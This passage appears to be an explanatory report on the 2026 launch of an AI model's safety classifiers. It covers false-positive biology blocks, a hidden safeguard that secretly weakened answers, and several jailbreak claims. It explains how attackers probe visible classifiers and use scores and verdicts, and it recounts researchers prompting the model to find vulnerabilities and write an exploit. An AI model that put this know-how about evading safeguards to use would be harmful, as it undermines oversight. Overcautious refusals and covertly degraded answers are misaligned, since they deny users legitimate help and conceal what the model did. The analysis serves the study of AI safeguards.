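| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 60% | 32% to 84% |
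| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 53% | 27% to 79% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0% to 22% |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The ranges are wide because 15 questions is a small sample. A classifier that blocked only 78% of school biology questions would block 15 in a row about once in 40 tries, and one that blocked 8% of questions on unrelated subjects could let all 45 through by chance. The result is encouraging for philosophy and mathematics, but it doesn't rule out false positives in those subjects, where an 8% error rate would be a serious fault.

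The control makes the main finding much more convincing. Opus 4.8 answered every question, so the blocks can't have come from the script or from a filter that both models shared. The blocked questions were also clearly harmless. One was about natural selection among giraffes, and another about how long muscles take to restore their energy supply after hard exercise.

The study's most striking claim is that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, the more dangerous subject. The evidence for this is weak. Of the 30 questions in the two subjects, only four got through, and all four were about virology. If the classifier treated both subjects alike, all four would come from the same subject by chance about 10% of the time. This is a p-value of 0.10, and researchers conventionally require one below 0.05 before they treat a difference as established. The difference may be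 real, and a test with 60 questions per subject would probably settle it.

The same calculation gives stronger evidence of a difference between some other subjects, with a p-value of about 0.02 for school biology against college chemistry and about 0.006 for school biology against college medicine. With so many pairs to compare, one or two low values could be luck. The gap between virology and computer security is too large for that, since chance would produce a gap that large about once in 20,000 tries. These calculations assume that the questions are a fair sample of their subjects, but the tester used the first 15 in each file instead of choosing them at random, so the true uncertainty may be greater.

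The study calls the biology blocks a "mis-fire", which is only partly fair. The questions were harmless, so the blocks were false positives. But Anthropic had said it would send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, and the classifier blocked 32 of the 45 questions in the middle band (71%), roughly as announced. Most of these questions therefore probably fell within the company's safety margin.

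The 43 blocked questions returned an error message, while most people using Anthropic's apps would have received an answer from Opus 4.8. The tester used version 2.1.161 of Claude Code, which may have been too old to switch models. Fable 5 requires version 2.1.170 or later, according to MCP Directory's *Fable 5 in Claude Code*. The older version probably didn't change which questions the classifier flagged, but it made the consequences look worse than they were for people with current software.

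### How 36% and under 5% can both be true

Most of the tester's subjects were close to the filtered topics, so the 36% can't be compared directly with Anthropic's figure. Comparing them would require an estimate of how often people ask about these subjects in ordinary use.

If 1 question in 100 is about the life sciences, and the classifier blocks 71% of those and nothing else, it blocks 0.71% of all questions. A session of five questions would then have about a 96.5% chance (0.9929⁵) of avoiding a block, so about 3.5% of sessions would include at least one. The study and Anthropic's figure are therefore compatible. With the other assumptions unchanged, 5% of sessions would include a block if about 1.4 questions in 100 were about the life sciences.

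This calculation spreads biology questions evenly across all users' sessions, but in practice they come in clusters. If 1 session in 100 consisted of five life-science questions and the other 99 contained none, the classifier would block the same number of questions on average, but only about 1% of sessions would be affected. A user in one of those biology sessions would have about a 0.2% chance of finishing it without a block. A biology student could therefore be blocked in almost every session while the company's average stayed well below 5%.

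The average also doesn't reflect how long a switch lasts. According to MCP Directory, Claude Code stays on Opus 4.8 until the user switches back. If a message is flagged early in a long session, a user who doesn't notice the switch can spend hours on the weaker model, but this still counts as one session.

Even a low rate of blocking can leave many users unhappy. Claburn cites an estimate of 18 to 30 million users worldwide. If 1% of them regularly asked about biology, 180,000 to 300,000 people had reason to complain. The volume of complaints was therefore poor evidence that Anthropic's figure was wrong.

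### Blocked at "hello"

The best-known complaint came from Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation. He wrote in a Claude Code bug report on GitHub that Fable 5 was switching to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of nearly every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a post by the code-review software company Hyrax, says the switch happened in six sessions in a row.

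The greeting itself is an unlikely cause, because more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that the program sends the user's message in a single request along with its own instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's project notes, the conversation so far and any open files.

Famulare had connected Claude Code to several outside data sources, and every request included their names, such as "IHME_Global_Burden_of_Disease_Historic_Projections". He concluded that the classifier was scoring the background text, which read like epidemiology, and that his greeting made no difference.

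His explanation is probably right. MCP Directory reports that Claude Code's documentation warns of a fallback on the first request, caused by material such as project notes and folder names. The user could test the explanation more directly by sending "hello" several times with the data sources connected and several times without them. Claude Code has a safe mode that turns off project notes and connected sources, so the test takes only a few minutes. If the blocks continued in safe mode, the cause would have to be something else, perhaps a fault specific to the account.

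Other reports were harder to interpret. One user could not get help with a résumé for a job in application security, and another had trouble with software for managing a laboratory. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, wrote on X that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. The developer Addy Osmani listed several requests that went to Opus for no good reason, including "What is a cell?", a statistics calculator for clinical trials and help with nicotine withdrawal. Osmani also blamed the letters "bio" and variable names such as "DNA".

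Claims that single words trigger blocks are the least reliable. YouTube's advertising filter looked like a word list to outsiders, although it probably scored each title as a whole, and Fable 5's classifier could easily give the same impression. Someone blocked after typing "cancer" can't tell whether that word, the rest of the message or background text they had forgotten about caused the block. The reports are still useful to Anthropic, which can look up the full request and its score. Famulare's report was especially useful because it described the request's contents and suggested a cause the company could check.

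His report also raises a problem for the seconds0 test, which ran in Claude Code too. Each exam question was sent with whatever background text the tester's setup added. That text wasn't enough to trigger a block by itself, since all 45 questions on unrelated subjects got through, but it may have pushed some borderline chemistry or medicine questions over the threshold. The Opus 4.8 control couldn't detect this because that model didn't have Fable 5's broad biology filter.

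Such effects can be large. In September, the biology software company LatchBio tested a successor, Fable 5.1, on the same biology tasks in two different programs. On one benchmark, the model refused 16.8% of the time in Claude Code and 49.3% in a program called Pi. Besides sending different background text, the two programs may have led the model to open different files, so the cause is unclear. Whatever the cause, a block rate measured in one program may be wrong for another, including the ordinary chat website.

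### The professional testers' figures

Firms and research groups that compare AI models encountered the same filters. They used far more questions than the seconds0 tester, but their results varied almost as much.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm that tested Fable 5 before its release, recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. Most of the affected tasks were science questions. The rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, but only 2% on GDPval-AA, a set of real-world work tasks. The same classifiers ran in each test, so the difference must come mainly from the tasks.

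Some other tests had much higher rates. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long, multi-step tasks. A chart in the article shows a fallback rate of 100% on another benchmark, ProgramBench. The 35% is almost the same as the seconds0 figure, but only by coincidence, since the seconds0 figure comes from short exam questions on chosen subjects, while Agents' Last Exam uses long projects in which a filter has many opportunities to trigger.

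Vals AI, another testing firm, showed how much the method of scoring matters. Through Anthropic's API, a flagged request returns a refusal unless the customer has turned on the fallback. A tester can count the refusal as a failure, which measures what Fable 5 does by itself, or let Opus 4.8 try the question, which measures what a customer with the fallback gets. Vals AI published both scores:

| Test | With answers from Opus 4.8 | Refusals counted as failures |
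|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

On the science test, Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. The two scores differ by about 38 percentage points, so Opus 4.8 must have correctly answered about 38% of the questions after Fable 5 refused them. The refusal rate was probably a little higher, because Opus would have got some of the refused questions wrong. The overall index barely changed because few of its tasks involved the filtered subjects, so a reader who saw only the index could easily conclude that the filters had almost no effect.

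The article also says that Vals AI found nearly 100% refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions. This seems to conflict with the seconds0 test, in which all 15 computer security questions got through. The tasks were probably different. MMLU asks for facts about security, whereas Terminal-Bench 2.1, which Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists among the most affected tests, has models do work on a command line. The seconds0 tester had already suggested that the cyber classifier might target practical work instead of concepts. Anthropic's launch post supports this, since it says the company designed the classifier to cover exploits and other offensive tasks.

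Professional testers had trouble telling which model they were testing. Claude Code recorded a switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so the evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had written what. For Agents' Last Exam, they reported a pass rate of 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% for tasks that involved Opus 4.8. The difference doesn't directly measure the harm done by switching, because the diverted tasks covered different subjects and may have been harder. If 35% of the tasks had been diverted, the combined score should have been about 21%, but it was 22.0%, so the evaluators may have counted some tasks differently when calculating the two figures.

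The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its full evaluation of Fable 5 because it didn't want to hand over its secret questions. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep Fable 5 requests and answers for 30 days, partly so that it can find new jailbreaks and reduce false positives. The rule also made it harder for outsiders to check the model.

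### What changed after the launch

Anthropic quickly accepted the criticism. On 10 June, a spokesperson told The Register that the safeguards were too strict and that the company was working to reduce false positives in biology. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Silicon Canals.

Fable 5 was unavailable from 12 June to 1 July and returned with a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged more harmless coding requests. Mercor, which tests models on professional work, compared the versions from before and after the withdrawal. On debugging tasks that use records from running software, the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. On tasks that involve connecting software systems, it fell only from 61.3% to 59.3%, and a separate test of agents showed no real change. This pattern is consistent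 with the new classifier often interrupting debugging, but the scores don't show how many requests it blocked.

Anthropic loosened the biology filters in August by retraining the classifier, and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. Users could now expect Fable 5 to help them understand symptoms, interpret laboratory results and study biology. Requests on virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to another model, by then Opus 5. In the announcement, Anthropic said it had launched Fable 5 with "almost all biology queries blocked", which is stronger than the "most" in its June post and consistent with the 15 out of 15 result in the seconds0 test.

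Nobody seems to have published a repeat of that test since the August update, although the tester described the scripts as reproducible and warned that the rates could change at any time. Repeating it would be an easy way to check Anthropic's claim. If the update worked as described, most of the school biology questions should now get through. Even 15 questions would be enough to show this, because a fall from 15 blocks to two or three could not plausibly be luck. The virology result is harder to predict, because an exam question about a virus is both educational and on a restricted subject.

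The closest thing to a follow-up is LatchBio's test of Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September. LatchBio ran 10,552 attempts at biology tasks, most of them much closer to professional research than the exam questions. The model answered only 7 of 100 tasks on one drug development benchmark and refused every task in the group that required long projects. It almost always refused work on dangerous pathogens, as intended, but it also refused some analyses of how human genes affect a patient's response to drugs. It never refused a task on model organisms, which are species that laboratories commonly study, such as mice and zebrafish.

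On the benchmarks unrelated to biosecurity, most blocks happened after the model had started its analysis. By then it had typically run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. In 40% of these cases, it had opened a type of data file that biologists use for measurements of individual cells. LatchBio suspects that the data triggered the filter. If so, a scientist could ask an acceptable question and lose the work halfway through because of the data in a file, much as Famulare's sessions apparently failed because of a database name.

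These results seem hard to reconcile with Anthropic's help page, which as of September 2026 lists biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. Both can be right because they use different definitions of a false positive. Anthropic deliberately blocks much professional biology that could be used for good or harm, so it can count a blocked drug-design task as a correct decision. The scientist who sent the task had no harmful purpose and would call the block a false positive. An exam question about giraffes avoids this disagreement, which is a good reason to use such questions in a test, but it also makes the test less informative about the people the filter now affects most.

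For those people, Anthropic offers its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved organisations access to models with looser biology filters. This may help an established laboratory, but Anthropic describes the programme as being for organisations doing legitimate research, so a student or hobbyist working alone would probably have to use the weaker model.

Fallbacks also remained common outside biology. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1, other models wrote about 4% of the output tokens. This can't be compared with June's 8%, which measured the share of tasks rather than text, so it doesn't show whether the filters improved. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that another model had to help with 23 of 267 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, or about 9%. On SRE Bench, named for the work of keeping online services running, the figure was 195 of 262, or 74%. Counting those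 tasks as failures cut the score from 22.9% to 10.7%. Together with Mercor's debugging results, this suggests that engineers diagnosing system failures were running into the cybersecurity filter about as often as students had run into the biology filter in June.

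## A hidden limit on AI research requests and its reversal (2026)

When Fable 5 launched, one of its safeguards acted without any notice to users. If someone asked for help building a frontier AI model (one of the most capable of its time), Fable 5 would still answer, but less well than it could. Researchers objected within hours, and within two days Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. The dispute was over whether users should be able to see when a safeguard acts. With a notice, honest users can complain about mistakes, but attackers can also learn which attempts failed.

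### One passage in 319 pages

Anthropic's launch post mentioned only the three filters that switched users to Opus 4.8 and displayed a notice. A fourth safeguard appeared only in the system card, a 319-page document about the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but Willison quoted the original on 10 June and credited Jonathon Ready with pointing it out.

The passage covered requests "targeting frontier LLM [large language model] development". Its examples were pretraining pipelines (the software that feeds a new model its first and largest body of text), systems for training a model across many machines, and AI chip design. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would weaken the answers by methods such as changing the prompt, shifting the model's internal states, or adding a small set of specially trained weights.

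Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share within those organisations would be much higher, which makes the estimate less reassuring. The safeguard would weaken responses to about 30% of their requests if they sent an average amount of traffic (0.03 ÷ 0.1), or about 3% if they sent ten times the average.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company introduced the limit because it worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic admitted that it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but such terms mainly restrain people who intend to follow them.

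### The objections and the apology

In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) describes a backlash that included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Some critics objected to the limit itself. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would widen its lead. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that the limit would hold back people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

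Others objected mainly to the secrecy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called it "shockingly hostile" to weaken answers without telling the user, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Nathan Lambert, who researches openly available models, asked in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why Anthropic hadn't built a visible classifier for AI research, as it had for biology.

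Anthropic then did roughly what Lambert had suggested. It apologised and told reporters that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and programs using the API would get a refusal with a reason. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June.

The change removed the secrecy but left the limit in place. Willison welcomed it but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. Lambert credited the company with acting quickly but said it had still broken researchers' trust.

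### Anthropic's reasons for hiding the safeguard

When Anthropic announced the change, it also explained why it had originally hidden the limit. The company said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust takes time. It said it could release a hidden safeguard sooner and aim it more narrowly, with very few false positives.

Visible safeguards are easier to probe. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that many automated jailbreak methods try repeatedly and learn from each result. UK AISI had recently published a method that found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers from only one signal, whether the classifiers flagged each attempt. Such a method gets much less information when a failed attempt produces only a slightly worse answer.

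But hiding the verdict only slows probing. A visible notice reveals a block after one request. Suppose a hidden limit cut the share of AI training tasks that Fable 5 completed from 80% to 60%. By the usual statistical standards, a tester would need to grade about 80 tasks with the limit and 80 without it to have a good chance of detecting the drop.

Commenters on the LessWrong post disagreed about whether a determined rival could manage this. One expected Chinese developers to recognise the pattern within hours. Another replied that people who had never seen the unrestricted model would have nothing to compare it with. That would make detection harder, but a rival could still use Opus 4.8 as a rough baseline and become suspicious if Fable 5's usual lead disappeared on AI training tasks. Because a large lab can easily afford such a test and a student with one failing project can't, the secrecy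 would probably have confused small users for longer than it confused the rivals Anthropic was worried about.

A visible safeguard may also need a wider safety margin. If attackers can see which requests trigger it, they can look for harmful ones that narrowly avoid triggering it, and the company may respond by making the safeguard cover more requests. Anthropic said that it expected more false positives for this reason. One LessWrong commenter reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, and added that the answer was good enough that they would not have known about the switch without the notice.

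A wider margin is only one possible response. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, suggests removing people from Fable 5, banning accounts or approving trusted users in advance. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's main targets were foreign adversaries, who can replace a banned account.

The claim about few false positives is the hardest to assess. mkotlikov points out in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that the 0.03% measures how often the safeguard acts, not how often it acts on the wrong person. The safeguard would act on about 300 of a million requests, and the published figure would be the same whether 10 or 200 of those were mistakes. Mistakes were likely because the code that loads training data can look much the same in a small company's project and a frontier lab's. Anthropic could have reviewed a sample of flagged requests and published the error rate, but it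 gave only the 0.03% figure.

The hidden version apparently let Anthropic launch only days earlier than it could have with a visible one. The company launched on 9 June without a finished visible version, and two days later said it would begin introducing one that same week. According to the revised system card, Anthropic put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to launch the replacement sooner, and would improve precision later.

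The LessWrong post also asks why, if hidden safeguards resist jailbreaks better, Anthropic didn't use them for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where the danger seems greater. One possible reason is that a deliberately weakened answer can itself do harm. If Fable 5 missed a flaw in a hospital's software because of a hidden safeguard, the hospital's staff might conclude that the software was safe, whereas after a refusal they would know to look elsewhere.

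### What users lose when they can't see a block

A user who gets a bad answer from a model with a hidden limit can't tell whether the model was weakened, the problem was hard or the question was badly worded. Suppose Fable 5 gives a poor answer to 10% of requests for ordinary reasons. Out of a million requests, 100,000 would get poor answers for those reasons, and the safeguard would weaken at most about 300. Almost all users who suspected sabotage would be wrong, but they couldn't rule it out for any particular answer.

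Mowshowitz argues that this suspicion does more damage than the safeguard itself. If users worry about 3% of their requests when the safeguard affects only 0.03%, they worry about a hundred requests for each one affected. He would accept a visible switch to Opus 4.8 in ten times as many cases, since the user would still get an answer. His argument is persuasive when applied to people who use Fable 5 for research. The LessWrong post reports that many safety researchers couldn't work out whether their own projects would trigger the limit and were very hesitant to use the model at all.

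Users also can't report mistakes they can't see. Complaints have helped Anthropic reduce false positives before, and after the reversal it directed people who thought their AI research requests had been wrongly flagged to its feedback buttons and an appeal form. Under the hidden limit, Anthropic would have had to find the errors itself, and it would have had less reason to look because few customers could have complained about a specific case. It could also have widened the limit without outsiders noticing more than a general decline in quality.

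Customers paid the normal price for the weakened answers. Mkotlikov compares this to a filling station that charges for premium fuel and pumps regular. The seller would have reduced the quality on purpose, whereas no one is cheated when a model falls short on a difficult task.

A hidden limit also makes benchmark results harder to interpret. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, although the two share the same underlying model. Anthropic could explain the gap because it recorded that Fable 5 had hit a safety refusal and switched to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials. A hidden limit would have lowered the score without leaving such a record, and an outside tester would probably have concluded that Fable 5 was a weaker model.

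Anthropic had to work to keep the limit's effect hidden. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, and the company began monitoring the model for signs of distress. It says the version it launched did not increase those signs. A less careful developer might have released a model whose confused answers made the hidden limit obvious.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and its limits

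One commenter on the LessWrong post criticized the hidden limit as security by obscurity, a term security engineers use to criticize systems that depend on a secret design. Engineers still follow the principle of the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key.

The criticism applies only partly, because Anthropic had published the existence of the limit and the general methods behind it. It hid when the limit acted, but a determined rival might have worked that out. Once rivals knew that some answers might be weakened, they could check important ones with another model or their own engineers. Public knowledge weakens the visible replacement less, because knowing that Opus 4.8 will answer a flagged request doesn't make Fable 5 answer it.

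The comparison fails because a classifier has no equivalent of a key. A modern cipher might use a key of 128 random bits, which has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. An attacker who tries a wrong key learns almost nothing about the right one, and the owner can replace a stolen key in seconds.

A classifier learns from examples and gives similar scores to many similar requests, so its decision on one request is evidence about others like it. An attacker needs to find only one harmful request that the classifier allows, without working out the whole boundary between allowed and blocked requests. Replacing the classifier means training a new one, which may have some of the same gaps. If a company published the classifier, attackers could test it privately as often as they liked, without risking an account.

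Kerckhoffs's principle therefore gives a company good reason to publish its rules and plan for attackers who have read them, but it doesn't require the company to publish the classifier or reveal every score. The company also needs defences that don't depend on secrecy, such as limits on repeated attempts and checks on accounts.

### What a verdict gives away

A block or a pass reveals more when it was harder to predict. Information theory measures this in bits, and a yes-or-no answer that was equally likely to go either way carries one bit. Constitutional Classifiers++ flagged 0.05% of requests in its trial on real traffic. At that rate, a verdict carries about 0.006 bits on average, because nearly every request passes. A tester who chooses requests with an even chance of being blocked learns about 160 times as much from each one.

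This is why deliberate probing reveals far more about a filter than ordinary use does. It also helps explain why people invent rules from a few visible blocks. Mowshowitz quotes two users who said they were rewording their AI research requests to avoid certain terms, although he suspects they were joking or guessing. With so few results, neither could know whether the terms mattered.

A verdict can also reveal something about the material a user submits. If a model refuses to discuss a piece of code, the refusal can be a hint that the code contains a vulnerability. On 28 October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike described an approach it calls guardrail-based vulnerability discovery. According to its *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, safeguards meant to stop models from helping attackers can point to problems that defenders can act on.

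One likely reason is that some classifiers check the answer as well as the question. If a programmer asks for an ordinary code review and the code has a serious flaw, a good review will describe the flaw, and that description may resemble instructions for an attack and trigger the filter.

To see how useful the hint could be, suppose that 200 of a company's 10,000 code files contain a serious flaw, and that a filter blocks the review of 40% of the flawed files and 2% of the sound ones. It would block 80 flawed files and 196 sound ones, so a blocked file would have a 29% chance of containing a flaw, compared with 2% for a file picked at random. The company's engineers could find 80 of the 200 flawed files by checking only the 276 blocked ones.

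If the same filter blocked 30% of the files without flaws, a blocked file would have only a 2.6% chance of containing one, making the block almost worthless as a hint. Fable 5.1's filters interrupted most of the tasks in one test of keeping online services running, so many of those blocks are probably weak evidence about the code involved. A more precise cybersecurity filter would spare programmers many interruptions, but each remaining block would be a better clue for anyone looking for flaws.

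The owners of the code gain the most from such a clue, because they can find the flaw and fix it. An attacker learns only where to look, and still has to identify the flaw and work out how to exploit it. But anyone can read open-source code and submit the same files, so attackers may examine a blocked file before its maintainers do. Even after a fix, people who haven't installed the update remain exposed. Companies can make this riskier for attackers by watching for accounts that submit large amounts of other people's code and get many blocks, though some honest security researchers would fit the same pattern.

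### Five things a company can disclose

A company can decide separately whether to disclose each detail of a safeguard: that a block happened, the block's category, the written policy, the score and the threshold.

| Information | Value to honest users | Value to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| A block happened | High: they can discount the answer, appeal or use another tool | Moderate: they learn which attempts failed |
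| Category | High when the cause is unclear | Usually low: they know what they asked for |
| Written policy | High: they can check a project before starting it | Low to moderate: it shows what the rules leave out |
| Score | Moderate: it separates near misses from clear blocks | High: it shows whether a new attempt came closer |
| Threshold | Low by itself | Low by itself, high together with scores |

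The notice that a block happened is the hardest to weigh because it is valuable to both honest users and attackers. A company should still give it, because without it users can't use the category or appeal under the written policy. The company can make the notice less useful to attackers by limiting how many blocked requests an account may send. It could also delay the notice by a day, which would slow an automated search, but an honest user might spend that day relying on a weakened answer.

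Revealing the category carries little risk and can save a user hours. With a label such as "bio", a user like Mike Famulare, who lost Fable 5 after typing only "hello!", would know to look for biology in the background text. An attacker asking about a pathogen already knows why the request failed.

Scores are more dangerous than verdicts because they give feedback even when every attempt fails. If one request scores 0.90 and the next 0.60, the attacker knows the second came closer to passing, even though the system blocked both. Scores also reveal the threshold. If a request scoring 0.34 passes and one scoring 0.36 fails, the threshold is between them. A company could share scores with contracted testers, who need them to find weaknesses, without showing them to everyone.

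A user who learns that a filter's threshold is 0.35 can't use that number without knowing how their own request scored, and the threshold doesn't show how many harmless requests the filter blocks. Published false-positive rates for different kinds of work would be much more useful to a biologist or a programmer, and would give an attacker little help with any particular request.

Since the reversal, Anthropic has told users when Fable 5's AI research safeguard acts and has given API customers a category, but it keeps scores and thresholds private. Its written policy is the weakest part. The revised system card says the classifiers narrowly target frontier development and should not affect most AI research, but it gives the same few examples as before. A student training a small model on several machines still can't tell from these whether the limit applies. A sentence about the size of project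 Anthropic has in mind would help.

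## Jailbreak claims against Claude Fable 5 and its three-week withdrawal (2026)

In the week Anthropic launched Fable 5, a hobbyist and a group of professionals at Amazon separately claimed to have got past its safeguards. The hobbyist posted a jailbreak on X, which Anthropic dismissed in a statement to the press. Anthropic had to take the model offline the day after the Amazon group's findings reached the White House. It maintained that neither method gave attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere, but the industry had no agreed way to test that claim. Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks.

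### Pliny's screenshots

Pliny the Liberator, who had taken part in Anthropic's public contest in 2025, claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 within about two days of its launch on 9 June. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny reported getting useful answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny published several screenshots and an alleged copy of Fable 5's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts.

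An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post didn't demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. The company had examined the examples and concluded that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public. Pliny had got the model to continue after it declined, which is possible with nearly every language model. Anthropic said its strongest protections were separate classifiers, which keep running when a user talks the model out of a refusal. It had also reviewed recent use more widely and found no sign that anyone had got truly dangerous content past them.

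The point about the classifiers is correct, but it doesn't show that they worked here. If Pliny's answers were as harmless as Anthropic said, there was no reason to block them, so the episode barely tested the classifiers.

Outsiders could check some of Anthropic's reply. A chemist could compare the screenshots with a textbook and judge whether the information was public. Anthropic publishes its system prompts, so readers could compare the leaked prompt with the official one. But a screenshot is poor evidence of which model wrote an answer, especially with Fable 5, which passed flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Some of the disputed answers may have come from Opus 4.8, in which case the filter had worked and Pliny had misattributed those answers to Fable 5.

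Raw API responses, which name the answering model, would have been better evidence. Lex had published such data about ChatGPT's router. Message IDs would have been better still, if Pliny had given them to an independent reviewer to compare with Anthropic's records. Contestants in Anthropic's private round had to give theirs to company staff for the same check. Nobody outside the company could repeat its wider review because it relied on private logs.

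Anthropic also used a stricter definition of a jailbreak in this reply than it did three weeks later. It told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak had to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon. On 30 June it defined a jailbreak as any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, and it counted the model's training to decline dangerous requests among those safeguards. Under the later definition, Pliny may well have found a jailbreak, though not necessarily a serious one.

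### Amazon's report and the export controls

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and offers Anthropic's models to its cloud customers. Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the findings with senior officials on Thursday 11 June. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) says it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

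The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., described a "national security threat" without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

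At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent Anthropic a letter putting both models under export controls, which are legal limits on giving foreigners access to sensitive technology. The order covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone. The American government had never before used export controls to stop a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

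The administration was worried about the model behind the filters. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share that model, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because none surpassed Mythos. If only the filters separate the public from such a model, even a small gap in them is worrying, because somebody may be able to widen it. Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used Amazon's method, but Semafor couldn't establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company.

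Anthropic instead judged the method by its output. In testing, it found that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

This is good evidence that the answers Amazon collected gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the method, because Amazon's examples show only what the researchers got from Fable 5, which may be less than others could get. Settling that would require testing the method on vulnerabilities that only Mythos can find. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but doesn't describe such a test. It also doesn't report how much code the weaker models had to search, which matters because finding a flaw is much easier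 when a model is given the faulty file than when it has to find that file among thousands.

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who had built Microsoft's first bug bounty. Moussouris told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". She said the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking the questions that ordinary defenders would ask, and that defenders need AI models to answer them. Her view calls for some caution because Anthropic chose her as a reader, but she has long experience of judging such reports.

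Moussouris and the government could both have been right on the facts, because a request can be useful to defenders and still be one that Fable 5's filter was supposed to block. They disagreed about how much such a failure mattered, and the government had no established procedure for deciding. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an essay from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a standing process in which federal agencies would reproduce a reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models before choosing a response. Anthropic published its comparison with weaker models 18 days after the order, but agencies using the process CNAS proposes could probably have run that comparison over a weekend.

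| | Pliny's claim | Amazon's report |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A hobbyist known by a pseudonym | Professional researchers at an investor in Anthropic |
| Audience | The public, on X | Senior government officials |
| Evidence | Screenshots and an alleged system prompt | A report on several vulnerabilities, with one exploit demonstration |
| Anthropic's assessment | Not a jailbreak of its safety systems | A minor jailbreak |
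| Consequence | A statement to the press | Export controls, 19 days offline and a new classifier |

Officials had good reason to take Amazon more seriously, since its researchers had written a report and obtained exploit code in a field that Fable 5 was supposed to restrict. But the consequences differed far more than the known danger did. Jassy could call senior officials directly, while a hobbyist with an equally good report would probably have had to post it online or hope that someone at Anthropic read it. Because of Amazon's access, the government also acted within a day, before anyone had settled how serious the finding was.

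A more serious result had caused no such alarm. Anthropic reported in Fable 5's system card that UK AISI, one of the outside bodies that test models for AI companies, had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours. Within days the institute had extended it to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. The system card is a long technical document, and this result appeared alongside many others. CNAS cites it as an example of how much easier jailbreaks have become to find.

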